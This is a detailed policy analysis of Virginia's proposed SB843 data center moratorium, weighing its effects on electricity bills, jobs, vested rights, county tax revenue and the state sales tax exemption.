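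The objection is weaker for everything else. A data center in Ohio doesn't need a substation in Prince William County, and it does much less to justify a gas plant in Chesterfield. Location can matter even for capacity, because power can't always get to where people need it, as the $444.26 price in Dominion's zone showed. Clean Virginia's *The Path to Affordable Power* (2026) blames rising costs across the region on the combination of data center demand and the bottlenecks that keep new power sources from connecting. A moratorium in Virginia would reduce some of the demand but do nothing about the bottlenecks. Some of the demand also wouldn't leave, since operators who want to be near northern Virginia's networks might wait until 2030.

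### If Dominion has already spent the money

A pause could also raise bills. Much of a grid's cost is fixed, so if Dominion builds a line for ten data centers and only six arrive, the remaining customers have to cover the shortfall. This problem gets worse as Dominion spends more, and it will have spent more by July 2027.

Supporters of SB843 can reasonably answer that developers with construction letters must repay Dominion if they cancel, and that GS-5 customers must pay for most of the capacity they reserve. Existing data centers would also keep paying. Stopping early is also cheaper than stopping late, so if Virginia is going to have too many data centers for its grid, it would be better to find out before Dominion builds 9 gigawatts of gas plants for them.

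But those contracts cover a developer that cancels, and who pays when the state forbids the connection is less clear. A developer could reasonably argue that it never canceled. If a court agreed, Dominion would probably ask the SCC to let it recover the money from its other customers. Perry could avoid this by exempting projects that have construction letters, but that would eliminate most of the relief before 2030.

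### If new rules can protect households instead

The most serious alternative to a halt is to let data centers come and make them pay. The state's October 2026 energy plan takes this approach, according to Thrasher (2026), in *Virginia energy plan targets rising power demand, affordability and data-center costs*. Dominion says that Virginia already has some of the strongest protections in the country for residential customers. Aton (2026), in *Virginia to offload more grid costs onto data centers*, reported that Nicole Riley of the Data Center Coalition said the SCC's July order would speed up a trend in which large users pay a larger share of transmission costs and households pay a smaller one. Riley may well be right about the share, but household bills may not fall even if it shrinks, as the arithmetic above shows.

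The July order should move hundreds of millions of dollars in costs away from the public, Aton reported, but it has large gaps. It applies only to new or expanding customers, according to TechInformed's *Virginia sets path to charge data centers for grid links*, and only to equipment that exists because of them. Chris Miller, the president of the Piedmont Environmental Council, pointed out that it doesn't settle who should pay for billions of dollars in regional lines, or for the gas plants. The commissioners said the GS-5 class could one day be billed for a regional project like Valley Link, States Newsroom's *SCC orders Dominion to develop tariff to assign more transmission costs* (2026) reported.

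Even the part the SCC has decided isn't in force yet. Dominion had 90 days to file a new policy, which the SCC will then review in another case, according to Piedmont Environmental Council's *State Corporation Commission Says Virginians Should Not Pay for Data Center Transmission*. Microsoft had until November to appeal and was keeping that option open in September, according to DiGangi's *Microsoft ‘preserving its ability’ to challenge data center transmission costs decision* (2026).

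This delay is the supporters' best argument on bills. Every project that Dominion connects under the old policy may leave other customers paying for its substation for decades, and a pause would keep the number of such projects from growing while the SCC finishes its work. But SB843 wouldn't start until July 2027, and the SCC may have finished by then. A pause would have to begin now and apply to connections to cover these projects. The SCC's rules also can't change the price in PJM's capacity auctions, where Virginia households compete for power with data centers from New Jersey to Illinois.

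## The data center industry and business groups

The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, opposes any statewide moratorium. Its members include Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta and Microsoft, so its position is a fair guide to theirs, though each company also speaks for itself. In November 2026, a month after Perry released SB843, the coalition's Nicole Riley objected to a "top-down, statewide moratorium," Heckt reported. Riley warned that states that "signal that they are closed for business" could lose investment, well-paid jobs and tax revenue to their neighbors. Her objection clearly covers SB843, though the quoted statement doesn't mention the bill by number.

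Riley objects partly because the state, rather than local communities, would decide whether to allow data centers. Glenn Youngkin, then the Republican governor, made the same case for local choice in January 2025. He said communities would reach different decisions about data centers and that "Richmond should not stop them" from taking the economic opportunity, according to Bisnow. This is a fair objection to SB843, because the bill would impose a moratorium on counties that want data centers as well as those that don't.

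But the industry's support for local control has been selective. In 2025 it opposed bill language similar to the current rule requiring utilities to tell localities about a data center's substations and transmission voltage, according to DLA Piper's *Recent legislative and local actions affecting data center development in Virginia* (2025). A county board would struggle to make a good decision without that information.

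### Jobs and output

Both sides use the estimates in JLARC's December 2024 study. According to the news site ArcaMax, the study estimated that data centers provide 74,000 jobs and $5.5 billion in labor income and add $9.1 billion to Virginia's economy each year. The jobs are a little under 2% of the state's total, and the $9.1 billion is a little over 1% of its economy.

The 74,000 figure comes from an economic model. Such models start with what an industry spends in the state, then add jobs at its suppliers and at the businesses where these workers spend their pay. Far fewer people work inside data centers. JLARC found that a typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 full-time workers once it opens, about half of them contractors. At the height of construction, which usually lasts 12 to 18 months, the same site can have 1,500 workers. If each of the roughly 400 data centers now operating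 had 50 workers, the total would be about 20,000.

Critics are right that data centers "don't offer much in the way of jobs once they're built," as a reporter put it in *Bipartisan legislators look to wrangle Virginia's data center growth*, a news story on state delegate Rip Sullivan's website. The story wrongly calls the industry "$9 billion a year" profitable. JLARC's $9.1 billion figure is the industry's contribution to the state's output, and more than half of that contribution is workers' pay.

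SB843 wouldn't put all 74,000 jobs at risk, because people who run existing data centers would keep working. If the bill applied only to new sites, crews could also finish projects that already had their approvals. If it also blocked grid connections, the losses could start in the summer of 2027, because owners would have little reason to finish buildings they couldn't power. Some electricians and pipefitters would find other work in Virginia, so the net loss would be smaller than the number of canceled jobs. But workers who specialize in data centers might have to move or take lower pay.

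Some suppliers could keep their Virginia jobs by selling to data centers in other states. M.C. Dean, which makes electrical systems for data centers and other buildings, plans a $412.5 million manufacturing expansion in Caroline County, according to an October headline from Potomac Local News. A factory there can ship equipment to a data center in Ohio, but the electricians who wire a data center in Loudoun have to work on site.

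The investment totals also need careful interpretation. DLA Piper (2026) wrote in March that the industry had invested more than $80 billion in Virginia in two years. The number is plausible, though the firm advises companies that own and build data centers and so has an interest in the debate. But much of the cost of a data center is for servers and chips made outside Virginia, so that money quickly leaves the state. This helps explain how an industry that invests about $40 billion a year could add only $9.1 billion to annual output in JLARC's somewhat earlier estimate. The investment figure is more useful for estimating taxes on equipment than jobs.

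### Whether projects would leave for good

A company that can't get approval in Virginia will build somewhere else or wait. The relocation argument depends on how many would leave permanently. A campus built in Ohio during the moratorium would probably stay there for decades, so Virginia could lose some projects for good even though the law is temporary.

According to ArcaMax, Virginia's Department of Taxation found that 90% of data center investment and growth wouldn't have happened without the sales tax exemption. This is the best evidence for the industry's position, because if companies are that sensitive to a tax on equipment, a three-year ban should drive many of them away.

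The losses may be smaller than this suggests. The 90% figure is an estimate of what companies would have done under a different tax law, which nobody can observe. It also fits northern Virginia less well than other places, because operators were gathering near its networks before the exemption existed. A company that needs to be close to those networks can't get that proximity in rural Ohio.

Companies have also been willing to wait a long time to build in Virginia. The capacity in Dominion's contracting process kept growing through October 2026, even though some customers faced a seven-year wait for power. Some of the projects in that process are speculative, but a company willing to wait seven years for electricity may also wait three for a site plan, especially if the two waits overlap.

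Riley warned of losses to "neighboring areas," but Prince George's County, just across the Potomac in Maryland, has its own moratorium until 2028. Developers would more likely go to Ohio, Pennsylvania or Texas. Many of SB843's supporters would welcome that, since they want fewer data centers near their homes. However, a new site elsewhere on the PJM grid would still add to Virginians' capacity costs.

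### The signal to investors

Riley's phrase "closed for business" suggests that a moratorium would also make companies in other industries nervous about Virginia. This claim is harder to test than the relocation argument. SB843 is limited to one industry and has an end date, so a drug manufacturer has little reason to expect a moratorium on its own industry. But any investor might worry about a state that approves a project and then refuses to let it open.

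Data center companies had reason to worry about Virginia well before October. In early 2026 the Senate's budget would have ended the sales tax exemption on January 1, 2027, eight years early, according to DLA Piper. The House would have kept it only for companies that met new conditions, including removing by July 2027 on-site power plants that emit carbon dioxide, such as gas plants. *Virginia reckoning with data centers* (Sowers, 2026) reported that by August the dispute over data centers and their tax exemption was "spurring alerts from law firms."

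The industry kept investing heavily through much of this period, but that is only weak evidence that political risk hadn't deterred it, because companies had committed much of the money years earlier. A cut in new investment caused by the events of 2026 might not be visible until 2028 or later.

Most of the harm to Virginia's reputation would come from the part of SB843 that could block approved projects. Perry could remove that part by exempting projects approved before July 2027. Other Virginia bills have included similar exemptions. One from 2026 exempted expansions of less than 100 megawatts at existing or approved sites.

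### Competition in AI

Riley's quoted statement doesn't mention artificial intelligence, the main reason federal officials give for building data centers quickly. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for faster permits to keep the United States ahead of its rivals, mainly China. Since Virginia has more data centers than anywhere else, a halt there might seem like a serious setback.

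This argument conflicts with the one about relocation. If a project moves from Virginia to Texas, the country still has it, so the more easily data centers can move, the less SB843 would matter to national competition. It would matter most if projects had nowhere else to go, but then Virginia would have less reason to fear losing them to other states.

Training an AI model, the stage that needs the most computing power in one place, can be done far from the model's users. Companies have put some of their largest training sites in Texas, Tennessee, Indiana and Louisiana. Northern Virginia has more of an advantage in services that must respond quickly or work closely with other companies' systems. A pause there could make some of those services slower or more expensive, but the harm to the country would be modest. The AI argument is much stronger against the nationwide moratorium that the Chesapeake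 Climate Action Network wants, because companies couldn't avoid it by moving projects to another state.

### Whether the industry pays its own way

The industry's claim that it pays its own way covers electricity costs, state taxes and local taxes. On electricity, JLARC found in 2024 that data centers were covering their costs, but SCC staff doubted in 2026 that this was still true for new ones. Data centers generate very large local tax revenue in some counties. The claim is weakest on state taxes, because the sales tax exemption spares data centers a tax that other Virginia businesses generally pay on their computers.

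Supporters of the exemption often cite the 90% estimate, but it weakens the claim that the industry pays its own way, because it implies that nearly all recent data centers would not have come without a tax break. The state therefore pays for some of the growth by giving up revenue. The exemption could still be worthwhile, since a company that pays no sales tax can pay far more in local tax than it costs the county.

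Pause to Protect Virginia, a campaign for a moratorium, wants data centers to be "wholly responsible" for the costs of their energy demand and opposes "lucrative tax breaks" without significant reforms. Virginia could in principle meet both demands without a moratorium, and it has partly done so. In June 2026, lawmakers taxed data centers' electricity use, and Governor Spanberger said the budget deal would "ensure this industry pays its fair share," according to Bloomberg Government.

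Earlier attempts to address data centers' effect on other customers' bills had mostly failed. A 2025 House bill would have made the SCC and the state's energy department determine whether other customers were subsidizing data centers. The version that passed covered only whether the current rate classes were "reasonable" and didn't mention data centers, according to DLA Piper's 2025 alert. In 2026 Perry sponsored SB339, which would have directed the SCC to consider the transmission costs that data centers cause. It failed, as did its House companion, according to the Virginia Conservation Network. The SCC then ordered Dominion to assign some of those costs to large new customers anyway. The industry can cite that order as proof that Virginia can protect households without a moratorium. Perry can reasonably reply that the legislature had rejected a chance to protect them sooner.

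### Vested rights

Developers' best legal argument would be that Virginia can't take back permission they have already relied on. This protected permission, called a vested right, lets an owner continue a project even after the zoning changes.

The Code of Virginia's *Vested rights not impaired; nonconforming uses* sets out a three-part test for vested rights. The owner must have a "significant affirmative governmental act" that allows a specific project and remains in effect, rely on that act in good faith, and take on extensive obligations or spend substantial money pursuing the project because of it.

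The statute's list of acts that count includes a rezoning for a specific use or density, a special exception with conditions, and a final site plan. A preliminary site plan also counts if the owner diligently pursues the final one. A zoning official's written decision that a specific use is permissible counts once no one can appeal or change it.

An opinion published by Virginia Courts describes an owner named Etheridge who wanted to build homes on land that a city had rezoned for planned housing in 1988. The city's zoning administrator later decided that the land could hold only an office or commerce park. The trial court sided with Etheridge because the owner could rely on the rezoning and had spent substantial money on the project.

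Informal assurances protect owners much less. In *Board of Supervisors of Prince George County v. McQueen*, Justice McClanahan (2014) wrote that a zoning administrator's "compliance letter" didn't give a landowner a vested right to build a cluster subdivision because the letter wasn't a significant governmental act. The Virginia Supreme Court had ruled the same way on a Stafford County zoning verification letter in *Board of Supervisors of Stafford County v. Crucible, Inc.*, with Justice Goodwyn (2009) writing the opinion.

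Under these rules, a company that owns industrial land where data centers are allowed by right, but has no site plan or official decision, probably has no vested right, since owners generally have no right to keep their current zoning. A company that won a rezoning for a data center in 2025 and then spent $20 million on engineering probably has a vested right. SB843 would still stop the county from approving that company's site plan, and the bill would conflict most directly with rights under the statute in cases like this.

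The statute is less help to a company whose finished building still needs electricity. It protects a land use, and every act it lists is a local one. It doesn't mention an air permit from DEQ, an order from the SCC or a connection from Dominion. A company could therefore keep its right to use the land for a data center but have no power to run one.

### Whether the state could override them

The General Assembly could probably override the vested rights statute, because one legislature can't prevent a later one from changing the law. The statute's wording is also narrow. It protects owners from a later "amendment to a zoning ordinance," which is a local law, whereas SB843 would be a state law. Its broader provision against impairing vested rights covers only "this article," the part of the Code on zoning. HB1515, which the General Assembly considered in 2026, would have gone in a different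 part. If SB843 were also placed outside that article, the provision wouldn't directly limit it.

Courts might still read SB843 as preserving vested rights, since they generally presume that a new law doesn't take away existing rights. Clear wording could defeat that presumption. The Etheridge, McQueen and Crucible cases all involved disputes with local governments, so they don't settle what happens when the state imposes the delay.

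Developers would then have to rely on the state and federal constitutions, which require compensation when the government takes private property for public use. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe wasn't automatically a taking. Courts must weigh the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the nature of the government's action. The Court also suggested that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special skepticism, and SB843's would last 36 months.

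Under that test, a farmer who hoped to sell to a developer would have a weak claim, because the land would still be useful as a farm. A company that couldn't operate a finished building would have a much stronger claim. If the company won, the usual remedy would be money, so the moratorium could continue, but the state might owe a lot. Virginia's constitution is unusually protective of property. It calls property a fundamental right, and the compensation it requires can include lost profits.

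A company with a signed electric service agreement might also argue that SB843 unconstitutionally impairs its contract with Dominion, but that claim looks weaker. In *Energy Reserves Group v. Kansas Power & Light* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Kansas law that limited price increases under existing natural gas contracts, partly because companies in a heavily regulated industry should expect the rules to change. That reasoning could also apply to electricity, which is at least as heavily regulated.

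Lawsuits would therefore be more likely to win compensation or exemptions for particular projects than to defeat the whole moratorium. Exempting projects with vested rights would remove most of the legal risk, but it would allow more data centers to be built, and residents near those sites might feel abandoned.

### Incentives since October

The vested-rights rules give developers another reason to hurry. A company that gets its site plan approved in May 2027 and starts spending will be in a much better position than one still waiting for approval in July. Even an official letter confirming that a data center is allowed on a site could be valuable, if it is specific and final enough to meet the statute's test.

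Dominion's contract totals could show a rush, but the October total is of little use because most of those projects were under way before Perry released the draft. County records will be more useful. In Stafford, the planning commission canceled its October 14 meeting and moved hearings on data centers along Kings Highway to November 18, Potomac Local News reported. The developer had applied before SB843 came out, so these hearings don't show a rush either. An unusual number of new site plans in early 2027 would be much better evidence.

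Political spending will take longer to trace. Campaign finance reports due in January 2027 will show what the industry gave lawmakers in the second half of 2026, when lawmakers were preparing for a session with several moratorium bills and an election in November 2027. Lobbyists report their spending only once a year, by July 1, for the 12 months that end in April, so the public may not learn how much companies spent to fight SB843 until about the day the moratorium would begin.

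## Tax revenue from data centers and what a pause would change

A three-year pause probably wouldn't reduce the tax revenue Virginia's counties already collect from data centers, at least at first. But it would slow the growth of that revenue, which is a serious loss for a county like Loudoun. Data centers supplied 69% of the increase in local taxes in Loudoun's latest budget, according to *FY 2027 Budget* (2026), an overview by a local group, Loudoun Coalition.

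### How a county taxes a data center

Most of the revenue comes from two taxes. The real estate tax covers the land, the building and fixtures such as generators, chillers and electrical equipment. The business personal property tax covers the computers.

Fixtures can be worth a lot, so how counties value them can affect tax revenue. Since 2022, state law has required counties to start with what the fixtures would cost to replace and subtract for wear, according to Prince William County's *2025 Data Center Industry Tax Revenue Report* (2026). The 2026 state budget also requires localities to assess fixtures at full market value (Virginia General Assembly, *Real Property Tax*, 2026).

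Owners of data center computers report each year what the computers cost and when they bought them. The county taxes a percentage of that cost, and the percentage falls as the computers age. By the sixth year, very little is left to tax unless the owners have bought new ones.

Prince William County collected $465.9 million from data centers in tax year 2025. Taxes on real estate brought in $221.8 million and taxes on computers $218.1 million, with the rest coming from furniture, other equipment and fees. So a little under half of the revenue came from a tax that doesn't depend on anyone buying new computers.

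### What localities collect

Loudoun County expects $1.3 billion in tax revenue from data centers this year, according to *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026). Royal Examiner's *As Virginia Officials Weigh Data Center Pushback* gives the same figure for 2027. Both probably refer to the fiscal year that began in July 2026. This revenue was $150 million in 2015 and $1.1 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Virginia county with 250 data centers begins to rein in building*.

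Estimates of Loudoun County's dependence on data centers vary because they use different measures of revenue. Buddy Rizer, the county's economic development director, said data centers provided 38% of general fund revenue from less than 3% of the land (Rizer (2025), in *Workloads, Watts, and Where They Land*). Loudoun Coalition says they account for 45% of local taxes in the fiscal 2027 budget. Both figures can be right because the general fund also includes money that isn't local tax, such as state aid.

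Loudoun homeowners have benefited from a cut of about 30% in the county's property tax rate over the past decade, according to Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026). But Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun County Adopts $5.4 Billion FY2027 Budget, Cuts Vehicle Tax Rate* reports that the average homeowner's bill was expected to rise by about $141 because homes had gained value, even though the county kept its rate at $0.805 per $100 of value for 2026.

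**Prince William's** data center revenue has grown faster from a smaller base. It was $22.9 million in 2016, and the budget proposed in February 2026 projected $549.7 million for fiscal 2027, about 28% of general fund tax revenue, according to Potomac Local's *Prince William bills to rise $203 under flat tax rate* (2026). That proposal kept the real estate tax rate at $0.906, but the board cut it to $0.865, and the average bill fell by $56 to $5,114, according to Prince William County's *FY2027 Budget Highlights* (2026). At the old rate, the average bill would have been about $242 higher. The board also raised the tax rate on computers from $4.15 to $4.50, so data centers covered part of the difference.

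Smaller localities usually have much less revenue at stake so far. Leesburg, a town in Loudoun, used $2.96 million of data center computer tax in a general fund budget of $95.2 million, or about 3%, according to the town's *Leesburg Town Council Adopts Fiscal Year 2027 Budget*. The town left its real estate rate unchanged, and the average residential bill rose by $33.44.

Louisa, a rural county between Richmond and Charlottesville, used data center revenue to cut its personal property tax rate, according to Cville Right Now's *Data center revenue helps Louisa County cut personal property tax rate*. Adams, a county supervisor, hoped to give residents real estate rebates later but opposed cutting the real estate rate because data centers would get the cut too. The distinction is sensible because when Loudoun County lowers its real estate rate, it also lowers the tax on every data center building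 there.

Some localities gave up part of the revenue to attract the industry. Potomac Local reported that Stafford supervisors complained of "almost zero upside" for residents from Amazon sites with long-term incentives, and that one supervisor questioned an agreement that runs to 2051. A pause would cost Stafford less per building than it would cost Loudoun.

### One data center over five years

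A hypothetical data center in Loudoun has $400 million of real estate and $400 million of computers. These amounts are close to Prince William's averages per building, though a large AI data center could hold far more. In this example, the real estate's value and the tax rates stay the same.

The annual tax on the real estate is $3.2 million, at a rate of $0.805 per $100. The rate for the computers is $4.15 per $100 of taxable value. Since January 2026, Loudoun has set that taxable value at 60% of original cost in the first year, then 45%, 30%, 15%, 10% and finally 5%, according to *Virginia Loudoun County Property Tax Updates* by DMA, a tax consultancy. The first-year tax on the computers is 4.15% of $240 million, or about $10 million.

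The table compares an owner who never replaces a computer with one who replaces a fifth of them each year at the same cost.

| Year | Taxable share of the original computers' cost | Total tax, no replacement | Total tax, a fifth replaced each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | $13.2 million | $13.2 million |
| 2 | 45% | $10.7 million | $11.2 million |
| 3 | 30% | $8.2 million | $9.7 million |
| 4 | 15% | $5.7 million | $8.7 million |
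| 5 | 10% | $4.9 million | $8.5 million |

The yearly tax falls by 63% in four years if the computers aren't replaced. Replacing them limits the fall to 35%, after which the tax levels off because the computers are always a mix of ages.

Tax revenue also depends on how often owners replace their servers. Prince William County reports that owners used to replace them every three or four years and now wait five or six, or longer. The slower cycle is good for stability, as the county says, but it also lowers revenue. In the Loudoun example, the steady yearly tax on the computers would be $6.2 million with a four-year cycle and $4.6 million with a six-year one. Owners could offset this drop by buying more expensive equipment, and Prince William notes that they often replace AI chips sooner than the servers around them.

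### A county that stops adding data centers

Suppose a county has ten of these data centers, each old enough that its tax has leveled off at $8.5 million. The next table shows what the county would collect under a pause, with and without continued replacement, and what it would collect if it instead added one data center a year.

| Year | Pause, owners keep replacing computers | Pause, owners stop after year 1 | One new data center each year |
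|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $85 million | $85 million | $99 million |
| 2 | $85 million | $67 million | $110 million |
| 3 | $85 million | $54 million | $119 million |
| 4 | $85 million | $45 million | $128 million |
| 5 | $85 million | $42 million | $137 million |

If data center owners keep buying computers, the paused county doesn't lose any of its existing tax revenue, but by the fifth year it collects $51 million less than the growing county. Its teachers and police officers will still expect raises, so the county would have to raise homeowners' taxes or spend less.

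Each cent on Prince William County's real estate tax rate raises about $12.6 million, based on the forecast in the county's *Revenues* (2026). Replacing $50 million would require raising the rate by about 4 cents, which would add roughly $235 a year to the tax bill on the average home.

SB843 would also affect revenue later than the table suggests, because a pause on approvals doesn't immediately stop data centers from opening. Prince William had 17 data centers under construction at the end of 2025, totaling 4.5 million square feet. If the bill applied only to new sites, these would open, fill with computers and start paying tax as planned. Most of the projects it stopped would have opened in the early 2030s, so most of the revenue would be lost after the moratorium ended. If SB843 also blocked grid connections, the losses could begin in 2028.

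Loudoun County's supervisors voted in November for a 12-month pause on data center building, according to *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months* (Cornfield, 2026), so some of the lost growth there would have little to do with SB843.

Before Perry released the bill, Prince William County forecast that tax revenue from business equipment, including computers, would jump 54% in fiscal 2027 and then grow by only 2% to 4% a year through 2031. It expected real estate revenue to grow by 5% to 7% a year. A pause would threaten the real estate forecast more than the equipment forecast.

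### When a pause would cut existing revenue

There are several ways the first column of that table could turn out to be wrong.

Owners might stop replacing computers if AI spending slumps, with or without a moratorium, but SB843 could make this worse. New AI servers often need more power and cooling than the ones they replace, and the bill might block the permits or grid connections for those upgrades. Upgrades matter a lot in Prince William, where 184 of the 621 megawatts added in 2025 came from expanding power at existing data centers. Perry could protect much of the counties' revenue by exempting work at sites already operating.

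A county might also lose revenue during a pause if its data centers are too new. Ten that had all just opened would pay $132 million in their first year and $85 million in their fifth, even with steady equipment replacement. In a growing county, revenue from new buildings offsets this decline. Prince William may be less exposed, even though about 4 million of the 9.8 million square feet in its fully equipped data centers opened in 2025. New buildings take time to fill, so their tax may rise before it falls. The county's data center equipment also had a taxable value of only 28% of its cost, which suggests that much of it was already past its most valuable years.

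The earliest loss of revenue could come from vacant land. Prince William assessed its vacant data center land at $5.2 billion in 2025, nearly a quarter of the value of all its data center real estate. At that year's rate, owners owed about $47 million in tax on it. The land's price depends on permission to build, so owners would have a good argument for lower assessments in 2028. The drop might be modest, since buyers would know that the moratorium ended in 2030. Existing buildings could meanwhile gain value, because their owners would face less new competition for tenants.

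Under a pause, a county with no data centers would lose only potential tax revenue from them. That loss would matter most to a rural county with few other prospects for a large taxpayer.

### The risk of depending on one industry

Loudoun County's revenue can fall short of its forecasts even when no data center closes or is canceled. The county overestimated its revenue one year because companies upgraded their equipment more slowly than it expected, mainly due to problems with the grid, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia's Loudoun County considers revenue stabilization fund*.

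The county's main protection is the Revenue Stabilization Fund, which the board created in 2023. The target is 10% of a year's data center revenue. The fund had $80 million through fiscal 2025, and the proposed fiscal 2026 budget would have added $47.7 million, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*. The total would be about a tenth of the $1.3 billion Loudoun now expects.

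A fund this size is enough to cover a bad forecast but not a lasting decline. In the example where owners stop buying computers, revenue falls by 21% in the first year alone, so a 10% fund would run out after covering about half of that year's gap. That fits how Robert Wertz, the county's commissioner of the revenue, described the fund to Marketplace, as a way to offset "blips in the budget."

According to Loudoun Coalition, the county is also using "excess" data center revenue in place of new debt to pay for construction. Its latest six-year construction plan takes $1.25 billion from local taxes, up from $903 million in the plan two years earlier. This is a better use of uncertain money than hiring, because a county can delay a road more easily than it can lay off teachers. The group also describes a strategy of slowing the growth of spending until homeowners, rather than data centers, supply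 most of the new revenue. A pause would force the county to slow spending more sharply.

Wertz has also changed the tax schedule, after a consultant compared the old percentages with market values, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun Business Tax Assessment Schedule Changes Effective Jan. 1*. The old schedule began at 50% and fell by ten points a year. The new one raises more over five years, with a larger share of the total coming in the first two, so Loudoun's revenue now depends slightly more on recent purchases.

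Debbie Neuhaus-Palmer, a retired teacher, told Marketplace that paying up to $1,500 more a year would be "not a problem" if it stopped the data centers. Loudoun has roughly 150,000 households, so $1,500 from each would raise about $225 million. That is far less than data centers pay now, but the county wouldn't need to replace all of that revenue if it only stopped approving new ones. Many of Neuhaus-Palmer's neighbors would object to paying that much.

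### What the sales tax exemption costs

Counties tax data centers heavily, but the state's sales tax exemption covers their computers, software, chillers and generators. The exemption runs until mid-2035, and companies that meet further investment and hiring targets can extend it to 2040 and 2050, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

Companies saved $1.9 billion through Virginia's data center sales and use tax exemption in fiscal 2025, up from $1.3 billion the year before, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). The companies reported these figures, and the department didn't check them.

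Other published figures are lower. Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Tax Breaks Divide Lawmakers in Virginia Budget Talks* (2026) put the latest year at $1.6 billion, and JoJack (2025), in *JLARC*, reported JLARC's figure of $1 billion for fiscal 2024. The difference between $1.9 billion and $1.6 billion is almost exactly the 1% sales tax that goes to localities, so the lower figure probably leaves that tax out. The $1.9 billion figure is the better measure of what state and local governments gave up together, and the $1.6 billion figure is the better measure of what the state alone gave up.

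The exemption's cost has grown far beyond what lawmakers expected. *Virginia Data Center Tax Exemption*, by The Commonwealth Institute, a research group that criticizes the tax break, reports that when lawmakers renewed the exemption in 2016, the forecast cost for 2021 was $56.6 million. The institute says the current cost is 900 times the original estimate, but its own numbers show an increase to about 34 times. Its claim that five companies received 82% of the benefit is better supported.

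### Whether it costs more than property taxes bring in

Sowers reported that opponents say the exemption costs much more than the property taxes data centers generate. Whether they are right depends on which figures they compare.

The $1.9 billion exemption is statewide, so comparing it with Loudoun's revenue alone is unfair. Loudoun and Prince William together collected nearly $1.6 billion in 2025, and other counties added to that total. The exemption and the counties' combined revenue were probably fairly close that year, so "much more" looks like an exaggeration, though it could become true if the exemption keeps growing by half each year.

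Yearly totals are also hard to compare because the state gives up sales tax once, when a company buys a computer, while the county taxes that computer for years. It is fairer to compare the taxes on the same equipment over time. For every $100 of computers, the exemption costs about $5.85. Loudoun then collects $6.64 in property tax on them over five years, before counting the building. Henrico has a lower rate, $2.60, and a faster depreciation schedule, according to Henrico EDA, the county's economic development authority, so it would collect about $3.12. On computers alone, the critics' claim holds for Henrico but not for Loudoun.

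But most of the sales tax lost to the exemption would have gone to the state, while all of the property tax goes to localities. The Department of Taxation estimated that investments from fiscal 2024 and 2025 would produce $1.7 billion in state taxes and $3.6 billion in local taxes over five years. The exemption on those investments cost $3.2 billion, of which roughly $2.7 billion would have gone to the state or regional transportation, so the state gets back less than it waives. The best version of the critics' argument is that a family in a county with no data centers shares that loss and gets none of Loudoun's property tax.

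Ending the exemption still might not raise money, because Virginia can't tax computers that companies install elsewhere. The department estimates that the state and localities together gain more revenue than they lose from the exemption unless more than about 62% of the investment would have come without it. For the state alone, the threshold is about 39%. The department uses an estimate from a 2019 JLARC study that 90% of the investment depended on the exemption and only 10% would have come anyway. That estimate would have to be very wrong for the exemption to lose money. However, the department's model somewhat overstates the exemption's benefit because it leaves out any tax breaks that localities gave.

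SB843 wouldn't repeal the sales tax exemption, so existing data centers could keep replacing their computers tax-free. The total tax waived would probably grow more slowly because there would be fewer new buildings to fill. That would look like a saving in the state's reports, but it wouldn't bring in any sales tax, because the computers for those buildings would be in another state or not yet bought.

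## The positions of county governments

County boards have tightened their rules on data centers, but mostly less than SB843 would. The difference is clearest in Loudoun, which earns more from data centers than any other Virginia county and has now adopted its own pause.

### The 23 exempted projects in Loudoun

On March 18, 2025, Loudoun's supervisors voted 7–2 to require a special exception for data centers in districts that had allowed them by right, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' *Loudoun County Eliminates By-Right Use for Data Centers, Increasing Development Hurdles*. Companies would face public hearings and a board vote. At the same meeting, the board exempted some projects whose applications had arrived before February 12.

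In the summer of 2026, 23 of the exempted projects were still unbuilt. Supervisors Juli Briskman and Laura TeKrony wanted these to go through the new process too, according to FOX 5 DC's *Vote delayed on proposal to halt Loudoun County data center projects*. On September 1, the board postponed the decision and asked the county attorney to review the proposal, because members wanted to avoid lawsuits. It planned to take up the proposal again on October 6.

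A second report, FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal that would have halted 23 data*, says the projects had been exempt from a "moratorium," which is too strong a word because the 2025 change only added a public vote. The proposal would have set an expiration date for the exemptions, but the board could still have approved any project that lost its exemption.

Nicole Riley of the Data Center Coalition told the station that Loudoun's reputation could suffer "because you are just creating uncertainty." Companies bought land and paid engineers on the understanding that they were exempt. Their legal protection probably varies. A company with a final site plan has a strong claim to a vested right, while one with only a pending application would have to argue that the exemption itself was a government act approving its specific project.

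The exemption also has limits. Supervisor Mike Turner said in D.C. Bar's *Data Center Boom* that a project loses its by-right status if its owner makes any substantive change to the project.

SB843 would be harsher on these projects than the proposal by Briskman and TeKrony, who wanted the board to decide on each one. As reported, the bill would bar the board for three years from approving any of the 23 that still lacked a site plan on July 1, 2027.

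### The 12-month pause

On July 22, 2026, the board voted 6–1 to have staff study a pause on all data center applications, including those for substations. Briskman, who made the motion, said residents had "basically been begging us to do something" about data centers, News From The States reported.

County Attorney Leo Rogers told the board that Virginia law allows moratoriums only in narrow circumstances, according to Venable. Rogers cited Virginia Beach, which delayed building permits during a water crisis, and warned that a pause probably couldn't cover applications that county staff approve without a board vote. The Virginia Supreme Court had ruled similarly in *Board of Supervisors of Fairfax County v. Horne* (1975), holding that Fairfax had no power to suspend the filing of site plans, which a county must approve if they are compliant.

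The pause that Loudoun adopted on November 17 fits this advice. The board voted 7–1, with one abstention, to put off legislative applications for data centers and electrical substations for 12 months, according to EcoPortal's *Loudoun County en Virginia frena durante un año la aprobación de nuevos* (2026). Legislative applications are the ones elected officials vote on, such as rezonings and special exceptions. The board may exempt applications that affect grid reliability. *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications* (Yurrita, 2026) gives a shorter period, but Cornfield also reports 12 months, so 12 is probably right.

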